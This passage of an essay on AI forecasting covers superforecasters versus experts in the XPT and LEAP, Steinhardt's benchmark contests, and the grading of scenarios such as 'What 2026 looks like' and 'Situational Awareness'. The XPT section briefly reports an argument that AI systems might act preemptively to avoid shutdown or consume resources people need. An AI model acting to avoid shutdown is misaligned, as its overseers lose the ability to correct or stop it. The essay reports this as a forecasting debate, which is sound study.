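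This weakens an earlier argument for the lower estimates. Hadshar reported in 2023 that, among both experts and superforecasters, people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of AI experts by this score, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This favors the lower figures if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Hadshar called that plausible but unproven, and pointed out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Accuracy on real events is a more direct test, and people with low estimates were no more accurate.

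The 38 questions tested very little of what people disagreed about, so the lack of a correlation doesn't make the two sets of risk estimates equally credible. Most had nothing to do with AI, and the benchmark questions tested only how fast AI improves. The teams also argued about what advanced AI would do. Sceptics said killing people in remote places would be extremely hard and an AI system would have little reason to try. Others answered that AI systems might act first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to survive.

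A survey after the tournament suggests that most of the disagreement was about this second part of the problem. The organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it. Knowing exactly when AGI will arrive would therefore have left most of the gap in place, and a few benchmark scores from 2025 could close even less of it.

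More XPT questions settle in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-term risks. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Their Brier scores will be 0.0081 and 0.0001 if he hasn't, and 0.83 and 0.98 if he has.

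## Has the gap between experts and superforecasters lasted, and what explains it?

Experts used to expect faster AI progress than superforecasters did, but this gap had mostly disappeared by spring 2026, and on some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress. Few of the newer forecasts have resolved, and the early results mainly show that both groups underestimated progress. A contest that began a year before the XPT helps explain why.

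### Paid generalists in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions about world events. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt later called the forecasters superforecasters, though he had not recruited them from the group identified in IARPA's tournament. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

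| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to mislead the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far into the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast was surprisingly bold.

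The size of the error on MATH depended heavily on the settlement date. Google published the 50.3% score, from its language model Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question settled. The best score before that was about 7%, so on 29 June the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The date matters much less for the longer forecasts, because AI reached the level predicted for 2025 three years early.

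Hypermind's website may have made the forecasts worse, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if the site had allowed wider distributions. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without this limit, but still gave only about a one-in-four chance to a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026. Minerva reached that score in 2022.

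Steinhardt believed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He had found the forecasts bold, even though he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But none of these researchers had registered a forecast, so his view was mostly a guess, and a year later he had a different impression.

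### Experts do better in the second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. The Hypermind forecasters' range for MATH included the result, but the MMLU score was again far above what they expected. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods of two models that existed at the time would already have given 74.2%.

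XPT participants had forecast the same benchmarks for 2024. Because 2024 had not yet arrived, Steinhardt used Metaculus' August 2023 forecasts in place of the actual scores and calculated the chance that each score would exceed a group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated group, this chance should be about 5%.

| Chance that the 2024 score exceeds the group's 95th percentile | AI experts | Superforecasters |
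|---|---|---|
| MATH | 15% | 25% |
| MMLU | 30% | 50% |

Experts and superforecasters both looked too cautious, superforecasters more so, and the later XPT results confirmed this. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. The order of the top two means little, because he was ranking himself and used two related benchmarks.

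### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, with a new survey about once a month. The panel has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. More than half therefore specialize in something other than building or studying AI systems. On most numerical questions they give a median and a range, and they explain their reasoning.

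In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Among forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Experts differed much more among themselves than they did from superforecasters. When *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked about the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of experts said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

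The experts' forecast for a programming benchmark proved too low within weeks. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult competition problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the best score for 2026 will be at least 33%.

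That score means only 5 of 15 problems. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about once in 20 attempts, so luck is possible, especially when several companies test several models. A reader also pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. So GPT-5.2 scored five times the previous best but may have solved only two problems that no earlier model had. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median, so we can tell from the result that experts were too cautious, but not which group was closer.

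Median time-horizon forecasts are available for every group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's list was 1.5 hours.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
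| Year in which AI reaches 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That nearly matched what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year, almost eight months later.

Their medians for December imply that time horizons would double about every seven months, which is close to the long-run rate that METR measured from 2019 to 2025. At METR's more recent rate of one doubling every three and a half months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to almost 8 hours by the end of the year. Even at the seven-month rate, it would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a modest slowdown, while the experts' median implies a severe one, with each doubling after the end of 2026 taking about two and a half years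 or longer.

These later dates could be defensible if some panelists expected METR to measure the capability well after models reached it. A model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would probably have a 50% horizon far above 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements in that range unreliable.

Superforecasters were also more optimistic than experts about AI's ability to forecast. An earlier LEAP survey asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' result on ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish" on this basis, though the company has an interest in the answer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the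 institute could no longer reliably distinguish several AI systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. The survey question may remain open for a while because it requires an AI system to beat the superforecasters' result, but all three medians now look late, the superforecasters' least so.

AI systems now compete with people in other forecasting contests. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap was not statistically significant. These contests cover many kinds of events, so they don't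 show how well AI systems predict benchmark scores.

Biosecurity experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI systems would reach a demanding level of performance in virology. Most experts expected this around 2030, but it happened in early 2025. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress too, so the study is better evidence of a shared error than of a gap between the groups.

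### Did superforecasters rely too much on base rates?

Superforecasters often start from base rates, or how often something has happened in similar past cases, which could make them expect less change than experts do. They would then be more accurate than experts when a technology disappoints and less accurate when it advances unusually fast. The XPT results fit this pattern, since superforecasters did better on climate technology and worse on AI. Superforecasters also expected less change than experts on a LEAP question about self-driving cars, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. For 2030, the experts' median forecast was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

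In some other LEAP forecasts, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, which they would not do if they always gave more weight to base rates. They expected 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while experts expected 25%. They also expected faster progress on 8-hour tasks.

A base rate also depends on which past cases a forecaster chooses. A reader of Steinhardt's first review noted that the best score on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. A forecaster who looked at other new benchmarks as well as MATH could have used base rates to justify a much wider range.

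### Had they missed recent results?

If the gap arose because superforecasters hadn't heard about recent AI results, it should shrink once they do. The XPT is a partial test, because participants submitted their initial forecasts around July 2022, just as Minerva appeared. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, hardly above the score Minerva had already reached. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing Minerva, and notes that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time.

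The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. But in their final forecasts, they still gave the eventual MATH result less than half the probability that the experts did. Missing the news therefore explains only part of the gap. The superforecasters may also have been less sure than the experts whether Minerva was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

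If the experts' advantage in 2022 came mainly from knowing more about recent AI research, it should have shrunk by 2026. By then everyone who follows the news had seen several years of rapid progress in language models, and LEAP's organisers often show panelists the current value of what they are forecasting before they answer. The forecasts have converged. LEAP twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between the groups by about half. Nobody can yet say whether these changes of opinion made the forecasts more accurate.

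### Did they fail to extrapolate trends?

This explanation fits 2026 better than 2022. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, scores were rising only slowly as models grew, so a straight line from past results would not have predicted Minerva's score. METR's time horizons did follow a clear trend, and the forecasts for 8-hour tasks predicted slower progress than that trend implied.

But both groups were reluctant to continue trends, and the experts were more so. In the XPT, too, individuals in both groups failed to beat trend extrapolation across all the questions together. This reluctance can therefore explain why almost everyone underestimated AI progress, but not why superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did in 2022.

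### Were the experts unusually optimistic?

Experts who agree to make public forecasts may expect faster progress than their colleagues. If so, the experts in a study would look accurate in a period of rapid progress, even though experts as a whole might have done no better than superforecasters. Steinhardt suggested this selection effect as one reason the XPT's experts did better than he had expected from talking to researchers. He also suspected that people think harder when they have to write down a number and can win a little money than they do in casual conversation.

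The LEAP results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this idea, in which people who work on AI, such as computer scientists and industry staff, expect more progress than economists and policy specialists. When the institute compared every pair of these groups on each relevant question, only 32 of 408 differences (7.8%) were statistically significant, and about 5% would be by chance. But the economists on the panel had also agreed to spend hours answering questions about AI, so they may be unusually interested in it.

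Repeating the survey doesn't solve this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the effects of question wording and of numbers respondents see first. It argues that a panel like LEAP can help separate real changes of mind from noise, because the same people answer each time. But the panel still includes only people who agreed to join, and their later answers can't show what the others would have said.

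### Could it be chance?

There are some signs that which group is more accurate depends on the questions, as we would expect if neither had a lasting advantage. The experts were more accurate on AI in the XPT but not over all 38 questions, and the superforecasters' forecasts for 8-hour tasks and ForecastBench now look closer to the truth. With so few independent results, chance could explain much of the difference in 2022.

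Chance is a less convincing explanation for the underestimates that the groups shared. Hypermind's forecasters were too low on MATH and MMLU in 2022, and LEAP panelists were too low on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025 and probably on time horizons in 2026. But all these tests were of large language models, so the errors may reflect a single, prolonged surprise at their progress. An analysis of earlier Metaculus predictions about AI, which covered a wider range of subjects, found weak evidence that users expected slightly more progress than occurred.

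The best explanation is that AI experts had a temporary information advantage in 2022, which shrank as news about language models spread. Selection and luck may have made this advantage look larger than it was.

### When does knowing the subject help?

Research outside AI clearly shows that superforecasters are better than ordinary forecasters, but it is less clear that they are better than experts. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. A well-known claim that superforecasters also beat US intelligence analysts by 30% is less certain, because the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market that may not have represented the views of the best experts. The analysts may also have trusted secret information too much because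 it was secret.

In AI, domain knowledge helps forecasters most when they have to notice a little-known result or work out what existing methods could achieve together. For example, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was lower than a score that Steinhardt could estimate from two published models. Some insiders also know results before they are published. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public.

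Steinhardt used this kind of reasoning to forecast scores on MATH. He listed ways scores might improve over the next year, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each could add. He thought a gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18. He had identified most of the causes but forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data. A generalist with no knowledge of the field would have struggled to make this list, although anyone could have used it once he published it.

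Domain knowledge is less useful when a public chart already contains most of the relevant information, as with time horizons. Having it also doesn't make people better at judging how uncertain to be. In 2022, Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost the same median forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024, at 80.7% and 80%. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, and theirs was 95%. A year later, Metaculus put the chance of a score above his 95th percentile at 7% and above theirs at 15%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to his practice in making calibrated forecasts.

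## Can a detailed scenario be proved right or wrong?

Suppose a scenario makes 20 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all of them come true is:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

Even if its author's probabilities are perfectly accurate, the story has only a 1.2% chance of being right in every detail, so one false detail doesn't refute it. The author should expect 16 of the claims to hold. Twelve or fewer correct claims would be a warning, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if the probabilities were accurate.

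In a real scenario, the claims depend on one another. If each of 20 claims has an 80% chance of coming true given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that all 20 come true is still 1.2%. If a single event decides all 20, there is an 80% chance that all of them come true and a 20% chance that none do.

A high share of hits doesn't prove a story right either. Suppose 16 of the 20 independent claims come true, and a sceptic had given each one a 70% chance. That result is only about 1.7 times as likely on the author's probabilities as on the sceptic's:

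(0.8 / 0.7)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 1.7

If the sceptic had given each claim 40%, the ratio would be about 800. Sixteen hits are weak evidence for the author if everyone expected most of the claims to come true, but very strong evidence if other people thought them unlikely.

### Claims, order, causes and speed

Graders can check a scenario's individual claims as well as the order, causes and speed of the events it describes. Kokotajlo discussed several such cases from *What 2026 looks like* in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

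Kokotajlo predicted the main technical steps in the right order. In his story, systems that predict text become chatbots, then learn to write notes to themselves while they work on a problem, and then work in groups whose members call on and check one another. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now build similar ones out of AI agents. He told Collier that each step had seemed the obvious next one, but that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He placed the fight over computer chips between the United States and China in 2024, but it began in 2022.

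A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. The story predicted capable AI agents in 2025, and they did arrive around then. Kokotajlo had expected developers to produce them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers instead used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. He called this part of his prediction "totally wrong". A grader who checked only the outcome would have marked the prediction correct, but someone who used the story to choose which research to follow would have watched the wrong field.

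The Diplomacy prediction is hard to grade even by itself, because an AI system called Cicero played the game well in 2022, three years before the date in the story. The prediction is true if it means that AI can play Diplomacy well in 2025, but false if it means that AI first learns to do so that year.

Causes are harder to check than outcomes because nobody can rerun history without the supposed cause. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship drive political groups onto separate parts of the internet. Some of that separation happened, on networks such as Truth Social and Bluesky, but Kokotajlo conceded that AI hadn't been necessary for it. The speed of AI progress is easier to measure, and the AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* mainly on that.

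### What a fair test needs

Graders should list the claims before checking any, because how they divide the text affects the score. In one sentence of his 2023 chapter, Kokotajlo writes that the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant fraction of Nvidia's chips. A grader could count this as one partly right claim or as four claims, some right and some wrong.

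AI systems have trouble with this step too. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked the language model GPT-4o to list the predictions in a newspaper article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. It found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run.

Each claim also needs a difficulty rating, or an author could get a high score by predicting what everyone expected. The best raters would be people who don't know what happened, since a prediction can look obvious once it has come true. A record of what other people forecast at the time would be even better.

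More than one person should judge what happened, and none of them should know what the scenario predicted. Publishing every grade also helps. Arb, a research group that graded the predictions of Asimov and two other science fiction writers, put its whole grading sheet online and offered $5 for each cell that a reader corrected.

Finally, graders need something to compare the score with. The best comparison is a rival scenario of equal detail from the same date, which Kokotajlo asked his critics to produce. Without one, graders can set a baseline by counting how many of the claims someone would have got right by assuming that nothing would change or that every trend would continue.

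### Turning vague wording into probabilities

Intelligence analysts also tend to describe the future in words. They might write that a politician has "a fair chance" of winning a seat, or that a country will "likely" end up "backing down". In an earlier experiment, people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a way to score such documents:

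1. The researchers list every event that the document predicts, including vague ones, and keep close to the original wording.
2. Several readers study the document and write down the probability that they think it gives each event, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average their answers.
3. Other people, who have not seen the document, find out whether each event happened. Nobody tells them whether the analysts expected it to.
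4. The researchers score the averaged probabilities as if the analysts had stated them.

Lehner and colleagues tried this on 14 documents about Iran, Iraq, Sudan, South Africa and terrorism. Twelve came from the private publishers Stratfor and Jane's, and two from US intelligence agencies. Three of the 237 predicted events illustrate the method. They come from a 2007 US report on Iraq and cover the period to mid-2009.

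| Predicted event | Readers' probabilities | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Syria shelters exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | Yes; yes |
| Outside countries are not a major driver of violence in Iraq | 80%, 85%, no answer | No; don't know |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | Yes; no |

When two raters gave an answer, they agreed 79% of the time. The researchers left out events on which the raters disagreed, such as the Turkish one, and accepted a single "yes" or "no" if nobody contradicted it. This left 187 events, of which 115 had happened.

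The documents were fairly well calibrated. Of the 34 events that readers gave about an 80% chance, 29 happened, as did 41 of the 51 that they gave about a 90% chance. On average, the probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points.

The average gap between probability and outcome looked much worse, at 0.356, compared with 0.5 for always answering 50%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the analysts' choice of events. Analysts don't usually write about near-certainties, and they mostly describe what they expect to happen. As a result, 61% of the inferred probabilities were between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated analyst who published only 75% forecasts would have an expected gap of 0.375.

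Scenario writers choose events in much the same way, so an average error is a poor measure of their accuracy too. Spicer goes further and calls the Brier score inappropriate for such texts. But readers can still check calibration if they agree on the probabilities.

Readers who already know the outcome might interpret "a fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. To test this, Lehner and colleagues had readers judge three of the documents at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same as for similar documents that readers judged years later. This suggests that hindsight had little effect, but the test covered only 52 events.

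The method would need two changes for a story like Kokotajlo's. Lehner and colleagues left out conditional predictions, but in a story written year by year, nearly every claim after the first chapter depends on earlier ones, so graders would have to decide what to do when an earlier claim turns out to be false. A story also describes everything in the same matter-of-fact way. Kokotajlo admitted making up some details to fill gaps, but readers can't tell which ones and might give an invented detail the same 90% probability as a claim he had thought about for weeks.

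### Grading "What 2026 looks like"

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded the chapters for 2022 to 2024. He listed everything he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction, including "The hype is building", and graded each on Arb's two scales.

| Score | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unambiguously wrong | Not used |
| 1 | Ambiguous or a near miss | Already generally known |
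| 2 | Unambiguously right | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Not used | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | Not used | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Not used | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

He judged 19 of the 35 claims fully correct. The last column below is calculated from his counts.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Claims | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
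| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

Spicer's bottom row lists 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong, which doesn't match the rows above it. He also reports an average of 1.43, which would take 50 points across 35 claims, but the rows add up to 47, for an average of 1.34. He changed several grades after Eli Lifland commented on a draft, so the average may come from a different version of the list.

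Either average is impressive for a story from 2021 that Kokotajlo didn't expect to come true in detail. The decline from year to year is unsurprising, because later chapters look further ahead and build on earlier mistakes. Spicer also had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had somewhat underestimated how capable AI systems would be.

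Spicer was most impressed by the claims that AI companies' revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recover training costs within about a year, that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 than in 2023, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5×10^25 calculations. The two claims that seemed furthest off were that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots stopped gaining users quickly, and that new factories would begin to end the chip shortage. According to Spicer, seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

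Spicer multiplied each claim's correctness by its difficulty, and the results averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10. Dividing this by the average correctness of 1.43 gives about 2.4, which is the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by the points they earned. Much of the credit therefore came from claims somewhere between expert consensus and speculation that followed a trend. The difficulty ratings may be unfair to Kokotajlo, because Spicer made them in 2025, when some of the successful claims may have looked more obvious than they did in 2021.

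Another weakness of the combined score is that it doesn't penalize wrong claims, however bold they are. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 3, while a claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be right scores 2. An author could therefore raise their expected score by filling a story with difficult claims that are probably wrong.

Spicer compared the results with Arb's for Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the combined score. Dividing 2.50 by 0.82 gives a difficulty of about 3.0 for Asimov's successes, which is higher than for Kokotajlo's. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, while those in Kokotajlo's story looked at most about three years ahead. A better comparison would be with other people's forecasts from 2021. Hypermind's forecasters made theirs in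 the same month as Kokotajlo and were much too cautious about language models, but they were predicting benchmark scores, so their forecasts can't be compared with his claim by claim.

The grading was also quick and not very independent. Spicer spent about an hour on it, or less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition and a few shallow web searches. He changed some grades in response to comments from Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's and a co-author of *AI 2027*. Lifland did not check every claim carefully.

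Other people have disagreed with some of the grades. Spicer considered the claim that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024 one of the story's best predictions, but Collier thinks it was at least partly wrong because companies trained some bigger models that year. For the claim about the largest training run, Spicer first cited a model that had used less than a tenth of the predicted amount of computation. Spicer corrected his notes after a reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3×10^25 calculations, which is much closer to the prediction.

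The story may also have succeeded by luck. If 20 people had written such stories and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did, and people would probably have remembered and graded that one. But Kokotajlo said in 2021 that he knew of no other story that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible, so there may have been few competitors.

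### Letting an AI system do the grading

Spicer also tried to automate the work with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. It did reasonably well at finding predictions. It listed 29, and he judged 23 of them valid, including two he had missed. But it also merged separate predictions, overlooked others, and in one case changed the date of a claim about China's plans for Taiwan from 2024 to 2030.

The model was much worse at grading whether claims had come true. Its grades differed from Spicer's by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. He tested it on the chapters for 2022 and 2023, where he had judged 12 claims right, 5 partly right and 2 wrong. If it had marked all 19 claims right, its grades would have differed from his by only 0.47 on average. It even graded a prediction about 2030 and made up a plausible outcome for it.

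This test used a small model from January 2025 that could not search the web. Spicer thought that much of the disagreement came from missing information, and hoped that a version with web search would reduce the average difference to about 0.2. Agreement was better in his earlier trial on Asimov's article, where OpenAI's o1 and Arb gave the same grade to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had listed.

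### Kokotajlo's own list of hits and misses

Most of the successes that Kokotajlo and Collier discussed in 2026 concern technology and business. AI agents arrived roughly when Kokotajlo expected, as did the AI assistants he had predicted for 2026. Collier also counts his revenue prediction as correct, because OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end of 2023, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use AI. His story has hundreds of millions talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the real number is already in the billions.

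He named three main misses:

- **Propaganda.** The story has a huge increase in AI propaganda and censorship between 2024 and 2026. Kokotajlo said that he had "basically missed this".
- **Chip factories.** He expected companies to build them faster than they did, and the shortage got worse instead of better.
- **Games.** He expected games to be important both for training AI systems and as something people would do with their AI assistants. He had overlooked how expensive it is for a model to process video and how little extra revenue a company would earn from it.

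Two of the misses also show the limits of this kind of grading. Kokotajlo said his claims about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge how wrong they were. He later added that propaganda could be having as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. If that is possible, graders should mark the propaganda claim "unknown", whether he counts it as a miss or a success.

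Collier asked how much this record should increase people's trust in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He said the newer scenario extends fewer years ahead but covers more technological changes, including AI systems that speed up AI research. None of the claims graders have checked in the older story tests that last prediction.

### Two scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

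Graders have reached similar verdicts on a second well-known forecast. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page essay by a former OpenAI employee, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the United States and China would race to build it. It is more of an argument than a story, but it contains many claims about computing power, revenue and politics that are tied to specific dates. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) evaluated these claims in March 2026, and *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) did so in June.

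| Claim | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in computing rises towards a trillion dollars | Ahead of the prediction | On track (exceeded) |
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025/26 | Benchmark scores broadly as expected, but no "drop-in coworker" yet | On track |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Behind, at $60 billion | Behind, but not formally graded |
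| Open models fall behind | Missed | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Unresolved | Open |
| US government AGI project by 2027/28 | Government response behind, deadline not reached | Open |
| Rapid self-improvement of AI in 2027–29, superintelligence in the 2030s | Not in the summary | Too early |

The two sets of grades are not independent. Harris states that Anthropic's model Claude did the substantive analysis, with criticism from Google's Gemini. Edison also used Claude to gather the evidence, and took some of it from Harris's evaluation. Their agreement therefore adds less confidence than agreement between people who had worked separately.

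Before the prediction's deadline, Harris called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, but softened this within hours when a reader objected that $60 billion was within a factor of two of the prediction and that it wasn't yet April. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by August. Whether the prediction failed now depends partly on whether it was about one company or the whole industry.

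"On track" can also mean different things. For the claim about college graduates, Edison cites a score of about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks. But he would change the grade to "wrong" if AI systems failed a much harder test, finishing most entry-level tasks without human correction by the end of 2026.

### The dispute over open models

Both graders count the essay's prediction about open models, which anyone can download and run, as a clear failure. Readers have disputed that verdict, which depends on how one words the claim. Edison grades the statement that open-source AI "fades" while secret methods give the United States a lasting advantage. The critique *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* quotes Aschenbrenner himself as saying that leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, so people should expect "far more divergence ahead" between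 their models and open ones.

The claim is wrong if it means that open models would fade. Cloutier and colleagues report that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

If the claim is that the gap would widen, it also looks wrong, though this is less certain. The 2025 critique cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind, and in June 2026 Edison put the gap at three to six months. But these figures may not measure the same thing. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, so a gap that is small on benchmarks can be large in practical use.

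Edison accepts that the claim is right so far if it means only that the very best models would remain proprietary. He rejects this reading because the essay's policy advice depends on a stronger claim. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their models and methods as national secrets, which achieves much less if rivals can download something nearly as good a few months later. One reader, Nick Laing, replied that open models were still far behind and that investors evidently believed in the proprietary companies' lead. Edison then conceded that "open models fade" and "secrecy gives no lasting advantage" were separate claims, and that someone could call the first wrong and remain undecided on the second.

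Edison published the conditions under which he would change each grade, which makes it harder for him to change his standards later. For open models, he would return the grade to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This threshold doesn't fit Aschenbrenner's wording very well, because if the gap grew from 4 months to 16, the models would have diverged as Aschenbrenner predicted, but the grade would still be "wrong".

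### Easy claims and important claims

Scorecards favour claims that are easy to grade, as Edison notes of his own. Spending on data centres, which has a published figure, is easier to grade than the claim that the United States and China are in an arms race. Harris concluded that competition between the two countries had intensified as predicted. One reader saw no arms race because he thought Chinese companies were mostly copying American models, and another saw little sign that China was spending heavily to catch up. Harris posted Claude's reply that the answer depends on how one defines an arms race.

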